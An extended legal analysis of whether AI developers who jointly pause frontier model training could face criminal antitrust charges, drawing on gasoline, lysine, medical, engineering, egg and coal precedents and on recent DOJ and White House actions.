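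National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the six functions the memorandum gives the task force. They include organizing civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, preventing overlap between investigations, recommending priorities and developing guidance on prosecutions. When the task force asks, other parts of the Department should notify it before opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges or settling. The reported terms require notice but do not mention a veto. Even so, a proposed indictment of AI developers would probably reach senior officials outside the Division, who could object before it was filed.

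Those officials would weigh competition policy alongside the president's directive that the United States should continue to lead the world in AI. The memorandum starts from that directive, and the misuse it describes is by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. An agreement among American developers to stop training would conflict with the directive. The Department might therefore want to end the agreement quickly, and a civil suit would be enough to do that. It might also hesitate to prosecute the companies on which American leadership depends.

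On December 3, the task force issued its first guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Eslinger (2026) reported the announcement in *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*. STL.News' *DOJ AI compliance guidance places corporate oversight at the center* (2026) lists the main areas of emphasis as limits on what automated systems may do, continuous monitoring and independent testing, all of which concern a company's control over its own software. The announcement named no newly charged company. The listed areas do not include agreements between rivals, so developers considering a pause still lack the antitrust guidance that the Department was reportedly considering in September.

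### The White House and the September accord

President Trump has publicly opposed a slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on September 29 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He was speaking about government policy, not antitrust law. Still, the Department's leaders serve at the president's pleasure and would know that an agreement to stop training went against his stated wishes.

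On the day of that vow, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord's reported terms do not call for a pause. The accord does show that rival developers can sign a common safety document with the government's open approval, at least when the document does not limit what they produce. Its external auditors resemble the auditor in form B, but the reported terms do not give them authority to stop training at any company. Under form B, an auditor's findings could stop training at several competing companies.

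## Convictions for limiting output: gasoline and lysine

AI developers had the president's approval when they signed the September accord. Oil companies in the 1930s also thought they had official support for a joint plan, but a jury convicted them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *U. S. v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), one of the two strongest precedents for prosecuting a joint halt. The other comes from the 1990s, when makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, agreed on how much each would sell, and two American executives received prison terms of about three years.

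### How the oil companies kept gasoline off the market

In the early 1930s, American oil fields produced far more than the country could use. After the discovery of the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price of crude oil fell at one point to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Some producers ignored state limits on production, and refiners turned their illegal oil into very cheap gasoline. Small independent refiners that used legal oil had little storage and few regular customers, so they sold their surplus at whatever price they could get. The industry called this surplus "distress" gasoline, and it pulled down everyone's prices.

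In early 1935, the major oil companies agreed to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners. They estimated that about 17 of these refiners in the Mid-Continent field, a region centered on Oklahoma, would have a surplus of 600 to 700 railroad tank cars every month. Each major company chose one or more of the refiners as its "dancing partners" and agreed to buy their surplus at the going market price. The companies signed no contract and set no penalty for dropping out. At monthly meetings, they reviewed a survey of the surplus and said how much they would buy, and a smaller group telephoned the companies that had not attended. The major companies ran a similar program in East Texas. The buying lasted more than a year.

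The buying program worked because a small market set the price for a much larger one. According to the indictment, independent refiners' sales on the spot market (for immediate shipment) were less than 5% of the gasoline sold in the Midwest. But about 80% of the major companies' contracts with wholesalers tied the price to spot market quotations, and retail prices also followed those quotations. The defendants sold about 83% of the region's gasoline, so they could earn more on nearly everything else they sold by buying up a modest surplus.

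Prices rose quickly. The low quotation in Oklahoma went from 4.375 cents a gallon on March 4, 1935, three days before the buying began, to 5.625 cents on June 3. Over the same period, the average service station price before tax in 28 Midwestern cities rose from 12.56 to 13.56 cents. The companies pointed to other causes, including growing demand and a new federal law against shipping illegal oil. The Court held that it was enough that the buying contributed to the increase.

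Prosecutors also alleged that the companies had persuaded the independent refiners to produce less, but the Court found no substantial evidence of that. The crime was keeping gasoline off the open market to raise its price, and the refiners may have produced as much gasoline as before.

### Why the Court did not ask whether the program was reasonable

A grand jury indicted 27 companies and 56 individuals in December 1936. After dismissals, acquittals and orders for new trials, 12 companies and five individuals remained when the case reached the Supreme Court. The trial judge had told the jurors that if the defendants had the power to raise prices and acted together to do so, it did not matter how reasonable the prices were. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought the jurors should have decided whether the program restrained trade unreasonably.

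The Supreme Court disagreed. The companies argued that they had only removed a harmful practice and let prices return to a normal competitive level. Justice William O. Douglas replied that price fixers had always complained of ruinous competition. If courts accepted that excuse, they would have to decide what a reasonable price was in every case, and a price that was reasonable one day might not be the next. Congress had not left it to judges to decide whether particular schemes were "wise or unwise, healthy or destructive". Good intentions were no defense, and the oil industry's special problems did not entitle it to an exception. In a footnote, Douglas added that an agreement to fix prices is a crime even if the parties are too weak to affect prices.

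This reasoning is bad for AI developers. A court deciding whether a training halt was justified would have to judge how dangerous the next models would be, which is harder than judging a fair price for gasoline. But Douglas was writing about agreements aimed at prices, and he relied on abundant evidence that the oil companies meant to raise prices. Developers who stopped training because they feared losing control of their models would say they had no such aim.

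The penalties were light. The trial court fined each company $5,000, then the legal maximum, and each individual $1,000.

### The officials who knew about it

The oil companies had some reason to think the government was on their side. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a New Deal law, industries could adopt codes of fair competition, and conduct that complied with an approved code was exempt from the antitrust laws. In July 1934 the secretary of the interior, who administered the oil code, wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum, asking him to set up local committees to end price wars and stabilize prices. Arnott's lawyer advised him that the letter was not exactly an approval but was "for all practical purposes a complete protection".

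The buying program grew out of those committees. Arnott described it to the board that advised the secretary, and he testified that he would have stopped if he had thought the board disapproved. The defendants also offered to prove that in May 1935 the board's chairman had asked him to do the same for refineries in Pennsylvania.

Other evidence was less helpful to the defendants. In April 1935 the secretary warned Arnott that agreements that might conflict with the antitrust laws needed specific approval. A board representative testified that the chairman had told Arnott the 1934 letter did not authorize any buying program, although Arnott did not remember this. The Justice Department had already questioned the legality of earlier buying programs that the secretary had formally approved. Arnott knew about the formal approval process and complained in a speech about how long it took.

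The defendants did not claim immunity, since they had never obtained the approval the law required. They wanted the jury to consider the officials' encouragement when judging whether the program was reasonable. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge rightly excluded this evidence because reasonableness was not at issue. Government employees might have known about the programs "and winked at them or tacitly approved them", but that gave the companies no immunity. Congress had specified how to obtain immunity, and if a friendly official could grant it some other way, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy. Even a proper approval would have lapsed when the code system ended in June 1935, and the companies kept buying into 1936.

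### What kind of approval would protect a pause

Under this ruling, AI developers could not make a pause lawful by getting officials to praise it. If a court applied the per se rule, the judge could also stop the jury from hearing about the praise. Stanley Woodward's offer of a meeting and the White House accord would therefore be poor defenses at trial.

Official encouragement could still affect whether a case was ever brought. In the gasoline case, the encouragement came from the Interior Department, while the Justice Department, which prosecuted, had doubted similar programs from the start. If Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division, welcomed a pause and the Division later indicted the developers, it would be prosecuting them for something its own leader had encouraged. Defense lawyers would cite Pate's exception for cases in which prosecutors' past decisions had caused confusion. A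 later administration would probably find that argument less persuasive than Woodward's staff would.

A statute would give much stronger protection. If Congress ordered developers to stop training above a certain level, each would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Congress could instead let them agree among themselves, subject to official approval. Douglas listed laws of this kind, including one that let associations of securities dealers operate under continuing supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers who kept a halt going after such a law expired would be in the same position as the oil companies in the second half of 1935.

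A business review letter would protect the developers more than informal praise but less than a statute. It comes from the office that decides whether to prosecute, and it covers a specific arrangement that the companies have described in writing. But it states only what the Division presently intends, and Congress has not exempted the conduct. While the letter stood, the Division would be very unlikely to prosecute the developers for carrying out the arrangement as described. Anything they had left out, such as an understanding about release dates, would be as risky as before.

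The gasoline case also involved a joint production cut that officials explicitly requested. In March 1935, with the secretary's approval, the code authorities asked the major companies to make 1.4 million fewer barrels that month, and the companies cut about 960,000. The charges, as the Court summarized them, did not cover this cut. Because the code was still in force at the time, the cut's absence from the charges is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat an official request that no statute authorized.

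### The lysine cartel

Lysine is an amino acid that makes chickens and pigs grow faster. Until 1991, three companies in Japan and South Korea made all the world's supply and periodically agreed on prices. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, opened the world's largest lysine plant in Illinois. Another Korean company entered the market at about the same time, and a price war drove the price of lysine down to about 70 cents a pound.

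In *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), Judge Kanne of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, described how the producers ended the price war. In June 1992, ADM and two Japanese producers met in Mexico City, partly to stay out of reach of American antitrust law. They easily agreed to raise the price in two steps, to $1.05 and then $1.20, but could not agree on how much each company would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market, and Ajinomoto, the longtime leader, thought that was too much. The price rose to $1.05 but was falling again by the spring of 1993, as each company undercut the agreed price to win sales.

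An example shows why they needed limits on volume. Suppose five companies each make 20 tons of a product, the most their plants can produce, at a cost of $600 a ton. With 100 tons on the market, the price is $1,000 a ton, and every ton they withhold raises it by $10.

| What the companies do | Total output | Price per ton | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five make 20 tons | 100 tons | $1,000 | $8,000 each |
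| One cuts to 16 tons alone | 96 tons | $1,040 | $7,040 for the one that cuts |
| All five cut to 16 tons | 80 tons | $1,200 | $9,600 each |
| Four cut and one cheats | 84 tons | $1,160 | $11,200 for the cheat, $8,960 for each of the others |

If all five companies cut output by a fifth, each makes 20% more profit, and their customers pay higher prices for less product. But a company that cuts alone loses money, and once the others have cut, each does best by secretly going back to full production. To keep its price up, a cartel therefore has to check what its members sell and make cheating unprofitable.

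The lysine producers agreed on both prices and sales volumes. In October 1993, Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met his counterpart from Ajinomoto in Irvine, California, and threatened to flood the market unless they reached a deal on volumes. Under the resulting plan, the companies would sell 245,000 tons in 1994, including 84,000 from Ajinomoto and 67,000 from ADM. Each company reported its sales every month to an Ajinomoto executive. A company that sold more than its share had to buy the difference from companies that had sold less. The executive later testified that a producer with guaranteed sales would be "very silly" to lower its price. The price stayed at the agreed level in January and February 1994.

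### The recordings and the sentences

The government knew about much of this as it happened. Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's lysine business, was embezzling millions of dollars from the company and tried to cover it up by claiming that Ajinomoto had planted a saboteur in the Illinois plant. ADM reported his claim to the authorities. When the FBI asked to tap Whitacre's phone to investigate, he confessed that the story was false and agreed to become an informant. He made 120 to 130 tapes over two and a half years. The FBI also secretly filmed meetings, including the one in Irvine.

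While working as an informant, Whitacre lied to the FBI, failed polygraph tests and kept stealing, and the trial judge found that the FBI's supervision of him bordered on gross negligence. The courts still admitted the tapes because other people at the meetings confirmed what was on them. The jury also heard about the cartel's efforts to hide, such as a fictitious trade association and a fake agenda that listed animal rights and the environment. Prosecutors would have no such evidence against AI developers who announced a pause in public.

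ADM pleaded guilty in October 1996 and paid $100 million, then the largest criminal antitrust fine ever, according to the Department of Justice's *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (1996). The fine also covered a second cartel, in citric acid, and CNNfn's *ADM to plead guilty* (1996) put the lysine share at $70 million. A Korean producer agreed to pay $1.25 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Top ADM Executives, Japanese Executive, Indicted in Lysine Price Fixing Conspiracy* (1996).

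A jury convicted Andreas, Whitacre and Terrance Wilson, the head of ADM's corn processing division. The trial judge sentenced Andreas and Wilson to 24 months each. The appeals court upheld their convictions but ruled that they deserved longer terms for leading the conspiracy. In September 2000 the judge gave Andreas 36 months and Wilson 33, according to the Department of Justice's *ADM Executives Resentenced to Serve Additional Jail Time* (2000). Andreas's sentence was the maximum for a Sherman Act violation at the time.

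### Why the court treated volume limits as illegal per se

Prosecutors charged a single conspiracy with two parts, one to fix prices and the other to allocate sales volumes. The judge told the jurors that they could convict if they found either part. Andreas and Wilson accepted that price fixing was illegal per se, but they argued in *United States v. Andreas* (N.D. Ill. 1998) and again on appeal that the per se rule did not cover volume allocation. If they were right, the government needed to prove with economic evidence that the allocation harmed competition.

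Kanne rejected the argument, calling the plan a "conspiracy to limit the producers' output and thereby raise prices", and wrote that courts had long condemned such limits automatically. A company that reached its quota in November had to turn customers away or make up for the extra sales by buying lysine from a rival. The plan gave each company a share of any growth in the market, but Kanne still thought it limited output.

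He recognized that competitors sometimes have a good reason to limit output together. College sports teams, for example, need rivals to play against, so the Supreme Court had used the rule of reason to judge their limits on televised games. Each lysine producer, by contrast, could have gone on selling alone. AI developers are more like the lysine producers in this respect, because each can train and sell models without its rivals' help.

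The lysine case is still weaker authority for charging a limit on output alone than Kanne's language suggests. The jury could have convicted on volume alone, but the volume plan also divided the market among the sellers and supported a price agreement. Kanne cited three Supreme Court decisions to show that courts had long treated output limits as illegal per se. Only one of them, *Socony-Vacuum*, was a criminal case, and the Court found no substantial evidence there of the alleged cut in production. So neither the gasoline nor the lysine convictions came from a case that was only about an output limit.

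Kanne's discussion of criminal intent might help the developers a little. He read *Gypsum* as requiring an intent to achieve the conspiracy's goal as well as an intent to join it, although other appeals courts require only the intent to join in per se cases. He approved a jury instruction that the defendants must have known the goal and meant to help accomplish it. Developers could argue that their goal was safety. Prosecutors would answer that the goal was to stop training, which the developers plainly intended.

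### Whether a halt to training would work in the same way

A halt in training would not reduce the supply of anything already on sale. When lysine producers withheld output, farmers had less to buy that year. An AI developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models to as many customers as its computers can serve. It could even serve more customers with some of the chips it had used for training, so prices might fall in the short run.

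The harm to customers would come later. They would wait longer for better models, and the old ones would probably stay expensive for longer, since developers often cut a model's price when a better one appears. Kanne noted that an agreement to limit output affects competitors' decisions about expansion, discounts and promotions as soon as they make it. If a developer knows that none of its rivals will release a better model next year, it has less reason to compete on price this year.

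A halt could also raise profits without raising prices. Suppose two developers each spend $4 billion a year on training new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If one stops alone, it saves $4 billion but loses $6 billion in sales to the other's better model. If both stop, neither loses customers to the other, and each saves $4 billion. As in the lysine example, holding back is profitable only if both do it. But new models also bring in new customers, so the developers, unlike the lysine producers, could not be sure that their plan would be profitable. If the next generation would have earned each developer another $7 billion, the halt would cost each of them a net $3 billion.

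At the Mexico City meeting, Wilson suggested that each company report its sales to an auditor of its choice, so that the producers could keep track of one another. A verified pause would need outside inspectors for the same reason. Both arrangements would also be vulnerable to companies that didn't join. The earlier lysine cartel lost control of the price when ADM entered the market, and developers who paused would gain little if a capable rival kept training.

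A pause might or might not be profitable, so prosecutors would look for evidence of what the developers expected from it. They had such evidence in both earlier cases. In March 1935, someone at one of the oil companies predicted in an internal memo that the buying in East Texas would lead to higher prices at service stations. The lysine jurors watched video of Andreas bargaining over volumes. The most damaging evidence against AI developers would probably be messages in which executives discussed how much money a pause would save them, or how long it would let them keep charging for their old models.

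## Good motives as a defense: doctors, engineers, egg farmers and coal

Executives' private messages might also help the developers if they show that the executives expected a pause to lose them money but wanted one anyway because they feared what they were building. A court might accept that motive as a legal justification. If not, jurors might take it as evidence that the executives lacked criminal intent, or prosecutors might decide not to charge them. Defendants in earlier antitrust cases have defended their conduct as protecting patients' health, building safety, hens' welfare or the climate, and most of them lost.

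### The doctors who fought a prepaid health plan

In the late 1930s, federal employees in Washington set up Group Health, a nonprofit association whose members paid in advance for medical care and hospital treatment. It hired doctors on full-time salaries, while most American doctors charged a fee for each service. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposed plans like this in its code of ethics.

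Prosecutors charged the AMA and its Washington affiliate with conspiring to obstruct the plan. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 summary of the charge, the two societies expelled or threatened to expel doctors who worked for Group Health, cut them off from consultations with other doctors, and pressed hospitals to refuse the plan's patients. The indictment alleged that the societies acted mainly for economic reasons and because they feared the competition.

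Prosecutors brought the case as a criminal one from the start, under Section 3 of the Sherman Act, which applies the same prohibition as Section 1 to trade within the District of Columbia. They charged the AMA, its Washington affiliate, two smaller associations and 21 individuals. The trial judge first threw out the indictment because he thought neither medicine nor Group Health's business was "trade", but an appeals court reinstated it. At the trial in 1941, the judge ordered the acquittal of some defendants. The jury then convicted the AMA and its Washington affiliate and acquitted everyone else, so no doctor went to prison. Time magazine reported fines of $2,500 for the AMA and $1,500 for the affiliate. Both fines were smaller than those in the gasoline case.

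The societies argued that they were upholding professional standards, and the trial judge let the jurors consider that defense. He told them to acquit if the Washington society had acted only to protect its organization, regulate fair dealing among its members and advance the standards of medical practice, and if its rules were reasonable and "not calculated to restrain Group Health". If those conditions were met, it did not matter that the rules indirectly held the plan back. This instruction was far more favorable to the defendants than the one in the gasoline trial.

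An instruction like the doctors' would help AI developers, but it would suit some safety agreements better than others. A common testing standard that occasionally delayed a release could qualify as a reasonable rule with an indirect effect on competition. A halt would be harder to defend that way, because its purpose is to stop the participants' training. The Supreme Court quoted the instruction while deciding another point and did not say whether it was correct, so a judge today could refuse to give it.

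The Court upheld the convictions by six votes to none. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that it made no difference that the defendants were doctors, because the Act applied to "any person". He also rejected the claim that the fight was a labor dispute, which would have been exempt. He wrote that the societies were trying to stop anyone from working at Group Health, not bargaining over the salaries there.

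A general verdict does not explain the jury's reasons, so the jurors may not have wanted to brand respected doctors as criminals, or they may have found the evidence against the individuals too thin. Either way, the result shows that a jury can convict an organization and acquit the people who ran it. Chief executives who signed a halt would be at greater risk of conviction than most of the doctors were, because their signatures would prove that they took part.

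The doctors' case also differs from a joint halt because the medical societies tried to put an outsider, Group Health, out of business. Developers who agreed only to limit their own training would not be attacking an outsider. But a pause works only if other capable developers join it, so the participants might be tempted to pressure them. If they agreed not to rent computing power to a company that kept training, or not to hire anyone who had worked there, their conduct would look much more like the doctors'.

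### The engineers who called price competition dangerous

The most important ruling on safety as a justification is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who sold their services to clients. Its code of ethics, as amended in 1964, forbade members to quote a price before the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. Clients were supposed to choose an engineer by background and reputation, then negotiate the fee.

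The government sued in 1972 for an order ending the ban. The society replied that the ban protected the public. It argued that an engineer who had won a job with a very low bid would be tempted to save time and money by doing less of the testing and calculation needed for an efficient design, and that clients would give work to the lowest bidder regardless of skill. The society said this would eventually lead to dangerous structures.

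The trial judge thought the ban was illegal on its face, so he made no findings about whether competition had led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether he should have made them, and held that he was right not to.

Justice John Paul Stevens explained that under the rule of reason, defendants cannot justify an agreement with just any reasonable argument. Courts look only at the agreement's effect on competition. The society's own defense showed that the ban harmed competition, because it could protect the public only by keeping fees higher than they would have been with bidding. Congress had already judged that competition leads to better goods and services as well as lower prices, and Stevens counted safety among the things competition improves. That policy, he wrote, "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad."

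He also rejected an exception for dangerous work. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if companies make them badly, and he thought exempting every such product would amount to repealing the Act. In his view, an industry that believed it was unsuited to competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

The case for a joint halt closely resembles the engineers' argument. Its supporters say that developers racing one another will skimp on testing, so they should agree to stop racing. A court that followed Stevens would refuse to hear evidence on whether the race was dangerous. Felstead expects judges to be skeptical for this reason, but he sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind. Its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought or sold a model, and competition for customers may do little to protect them.

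That reply is weaker than it looks. A bridge collapse can also injure people who did not hire the engineer, and Stevens expressly mentioned harm to "the public at large". The developers could then argue only that the harm from AI would be on a larger scale. The risk of a disaster that no later court could remedy might sway a judge, but nothing in the opinion makes the answer depend on how bad the harm would be.

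The Court left some room for safety rules. Each engineer could decide alone not to quote a price, and each client could decide that quality mattered more than cost. In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld limits on how companies market a product when those limits served mainly to protect people from harm and did not reduce competition. The society could also ask the trial court to permit a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. By analogy, developers could probably agree not to misrepresent safety test results, which would leave each free to train whatever it liked.

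The case is a limited precedent for two reasons. It was a civil suit, so the society risked an injunction, not a conviction. The ban also concerned price, which courts protect more strictly than any other aspect of competition, and developers who halted training would still set their own prices. But a halt would suppress their main form of competition, which is building better models.

Later courts have also considered good causes when defendants presented them as benefits to competition. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department brought a civil case against the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities for agreeing to award financial aid only according to need. The Third Circuit ordered a fuller hearing in 1993, partly because the agreement might have widened the choices of students who could not otherwise afford those schools. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the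 Supreme Court considered whether limits on college athletes' pay gave fans a distinct product, but it struck down the limits under review and refused to excuse them on broader social grounds.

Developers could present a common safety test in the same way. Suppose hospitals refuse to buy AI systems because they cannot tell which ones are reliable. If rival developers adopt a shared test, the hospitals may start buying, and the developers would compete for customers that none of them had before. Such a benefit is harder to find in a halt. The developers might argue that a catastrophe would destroy public trust and the whole market with it, so stopping now preserves competition later. A judge would have to accept that forecast and then weigh it against a certain loss of competition today.

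One antitrust expert surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce doubted that anyone in government should attempt this sort of balancing. The expert thought the engineers' case arguably prohibits it, and warned that officials who excused one restraint for safety would soon be asked to excuse others for whatever cause was popular. This objection is strongest when the justification is openly social, and weaker in the hospital example, where both the harm and the benefit concern competition.

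Even a well-framed benefit would help the defendants in a criminal case only if the judge applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

### Two juries and the egg producers

Two civil trials over eggs show how much that choice of rule can matter. In the early 2000s, United Egg Producers, an industry group, began certifying farms that met its animal-welfare standards, which mainly required more cage space, eventually at least 67 square inches per hen. A farmer who had allowed 50 square inches would have to keep about a quarter fewer hens in the same cages. Farmers could build more barns, but that took time and money, and they would produce fewer eggs in the meantime.

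Egg buyers sued, claiming that the producers had used hen welfare as a pretext for cutting supply. They pointed to rules that seemed to go further than welfare required. A certified company had to follow the standards for all its hens, even those whose eggs would not carry the seal, and it could not refill cages when hens died. The producers answered that shoppers and supermarkets wanted better treatment of hens, and that adding new birds to an established cage led to fighting and disease. The buyers also complained of measures unrelated to welfare, such as joint exports and the early slaughter of hens.

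In June 2018, a federal jury in Pennsylvania decided a class action by direct buyers against the remaining defendants, Rose Acre Farms, R.W. Sauder and Ohio Fresh Eggs. The judge applied the rule of reason, so the jurors had to decide both whether there was an agreement to reduce the supply of eggs and whether it was an unreasonable restraint. They found that there was an agreement but that it was not an unreasonable restraint, so the producers won. In 2020, the Third Circuit upheld the verdict and the judge's decision to use the rule of reason.

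In November 2023, a federal jury in Illinois reached the opposite result in a suit by Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestlé. Rose Acre was again a defendant, this time with Cal-Maine Foods, United Egg Producers and a related exporters' group. The court asked the jurors whether there was a conspiracy to restrict supply, how it was carried out, who joined it and whether it injured the food companies. The jurors found that the producers had exported eggs to shrink the domestic supply and had limited the number of hens, including through the rules on cage space. They later set damages at $17.7 million, which antitrust law triples to about $53 million.

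The trials had different plaintiffs, defendants and evidence, so the different verdicts do not prove that one jury cared more about hen welfare than the other. Both juries found an agreement to limit supply. If the Pennsylvania judge had applied the per se rule, that finding alone would have been enough to condemn the agreement, and the jurors would never have reached the question on which the producers won. AI developers with a sympathetic safety rationale would therefore depend heavily on being allowed to present it.

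The egg cases also suggest how a jury might test that story. Prosecutors would look for terms in the halt agreement that did not reduce danger, just as the egg buyers focused on the ban on replacing dead hens. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to defend than one that also stopped developers from training small models or improving old ones. The developers would also seem more sincere if they had set the limit on the advice of outside scientists and without discussing revenue.

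### The claim that investors cut coal output for the climate

A current lawsuit comes closer to a joint halt, because it concerns an alleged plan to cut output in response to a global danger. In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. Two more states joined later. The three firms were among the largest shareholders in nine competing American coal companies, and together they held between a quarter and about a third of the shares in seven of them.

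The states said the managers had agreed to use those shares to make the companies mine less coal. All three joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2021, BlackRock and Vanguard on the same day. Members pledged to work toward net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 across the assets they managed. BlackRock and State Street also voted against coal company directors whose climate disclosures they considered inadequate, while Vanguard met with the management of several of the companies.

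According to the complaint, the price of coal from the southern Powder River Basin, a mining region in Wyoming and Montana, rose 21.2% between 2019 and 2022. The companies with these shareholders still cut their output 18.2%, while privately owned rivals increased theirs 6.1%. The managers objected to the 2019 starting date because demand for energy collapsed during the pandemic, and output rose if the comparison begins in 2020.

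Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case proceed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025). He found the evidence of an agreement "a close call", even though he had to assume that the states' allegations were true. He wrote that joining a climate initiative was a commitment to the public and not necessarily one by the managers to one another. That distinction would help developers who made parallel public pledges about pausing (form A).

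Parallel conduct alone does not prove an agreement, so plaintiffs without direct evidence need additional facts that point to one. Kernodle counted the managers' shared belief in a moral duty to fight climate change as one such fact, and the profit they stood to make from higher coal prices as another. He added that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations."

This use of a moral motive is questionable because people who share a moral belief often act alike without agreeing to, as when two strangers both give to a famine appeal. Kernodle's better point was that the plan was more likely to succeed if all three managers took part, which gave each of them a reason to seek the others' cooperation. That point applies even more strongly to AI. Anthropic has said publicly that stopping alone would achieve little, and prosecutors could cite this to explain why the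 company would want an agreement.

Kernodle declined to apply the per se rule to the output cut. He wrote that an agreement by competitors to reduce output in their own industry is illegal per se, but the states had accused investors of pressing companies in another industry. Courts had never judged such an arrangement, and the Supreme Court reserves the per se rule for restraints that judges have considerable experience with. AI developers would be limiting their own output, so his first reason would not help them, but they could argue that no court has judged a safety halt either.

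The case has since narrowed. The Climate Litigation Database's docket, *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, records that Vanguard settled in February 2026. Vanguard denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not urge any company to reduce its carbon emissions or take part in organizations that advocate output targets. BlackRock and State Street kept fighting the suit. In November, Jarvis (2026), in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*, reported that the judge had dismissed parts of the suit but let Iowa and Nebraska pursue claims on behalf of their electricity consumers. So far, the court has not found that any of the managers broke the law.

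### What federal officials said about the coal case

The Justice Department and the FTC are not parties to the suit, but in May 2025 they supported the states in a statement of interest, a document in which the government gives a court its view of the law. They accepted that ordinary index investing is lawful but argued that managers lose their legal protection when they use shares in competing companies to encourage a market-wide cut in output.

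Gail Slater, who then led the Antitrust Division, rejected social aims as an excuse in the Justice Department's announcement, quoting the Supreme Court's statement that "social justifications" for anticompetitive conduct "do not make it any less unlawful". The quotation comes from a 1990 decision against lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised the lawyers' pay. The lawyers said that better pay would improve the defense of the poor, but the Court condemned their boycott under the per se rule. That case was also civil, brought by the FTC.

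According to the FTC's summary of the statement, public, industry-wide initiatives can violate the antitrust laws even when the participants cite social concerns. Developers would therefore gain no legal protection from announcing a pause at a press conference.

On its face, the statement is bad news for a joint halt, because in it the Division's leaders treated an alleged output cut with a widely shared humanitarian aim as an ordinary antitrust violation. But their reasons were also political. Slater tied the filing to President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency and his order to produce more coal. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson accused the managers of "climate change scaremongering". The statement, as ESG Dive quoted it, warned of conduct that "undermines America's energy dominance". The administration also wants dominance in AI, and an official who thought warnings about AI were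 exaggerated could describe a halt in nearly the same words.

Supporting the states was still far from seeking an indictment. The government was explaining the law in a case that others had brought, which took little effort and did not require it to prove anything. Much of its argument concerned Section 7 of the Clayton Act, a law on mergers and share purchases that carries no criminal penalties. The remaining claims fell under the Sherman Act, but Kernodle applied the rule of reason to them, and the Division generally does not prosecute under that rule. A civil plaintiff needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor would have to prove a conspiracy beyond a reasonable doubt and would have little hope of doing so with evidence that a judge called a close call even while assuming it was true.

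The Department's announcement did not mention criminal law or possible charges against executives. Slater has left, and her successors have not said whether they would apply the same reasoning to AI safety. The filing is good evidence that the Division would oppose a joint halt in civil court, but weak evidence that anyone there would treat one as a crime.

### What sincerity could still do for the developers

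If safety fails as a legal justification, it might still count as evidence about intent. How much it counted would depend on the judge's instructions. In a per se case, most courts would disregard it because they require only an intent to make the agreement. A sincere safety motive would matter more if the judge applied the fuller intent test of *Gypsum*, or gave an instruction like those in the doctors' trial and *DaVita*. In *DaVita*, a 2022 no-poach trial, the jurors had to find that the defendants' purpose was to end meaningful competition for employees.

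Prosecutors would not have to show that the developers' fears were false. They could accept that the executives feared a catastrophe and argue that they also wanted to spend less on computing. Similarly, the doctors probably did believe that salaried medicine was bad for patients, but it was also bad for doctors who charged by the visit. Developers could make their safety motive more believable with evidence that the halt hurt them financially, such as canceled contracts or a fall in their share price.

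Even a strict judge could not keep the motive entirely from the jury. Under form C, the government's main exhibit would be the signed agreement, and the companies would presumably have explained in its opening paragraphs that they were stopping because the next models might be dangerous. The judge could tell the jurors that this reason was irrelevant, but they would have read it, and the government could not appeal if they acquitted. Prosecutors might therefore hesitate to bring charges.

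Sincerity may therefore help defendants most before any charge is filed. The Justice Department's past choices offer some support for this. The engineers' ban was public, their society enforced it, and the courts held it illegal on its face, yet the Department asked only for an injunction. In the coal case, it has only filed a statement in a civil suit brought by others. It did indict the doctors, but they had threatened people who wanted to work for a competitor. In these cases, coercion of outsiders seems to explain the choice of criminal charges better than the defendants' motives do.

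Three cases in nearly ninety years are too few to establish a policy, and the officials who chose the milder course may have done so to get a quick order ending the conduct rather than out of sympathy. Any leniency would also depend on whether the officials in charge believed the developers. Ferguson, who called the managers' climate concerns scaremongering, has already described the AI industry's request for an exemption as moat-digging. He cannot bring criminal charges, but an Assistant Attorney General who shared his view could, and would see a sincere safety motive as a pretext.

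## Two inquiries into automakers: smog controls in the 1960s and emission limits in 2019

Federal prosecutors once came close to charging companies with agreeing to slow down a technology. In the 1960s, a grand jury spent eighteen months investigating whether American carmakers had conspired to delay devices that reduce smog. Justice Department staff drew up a list of defendants, but the Department sued the companies in civil court instead. In 2019, the Antitrust Division investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to limit emissions. That inquiry began the day after President Trump attacked the deal and ended without a civil or criminal case.

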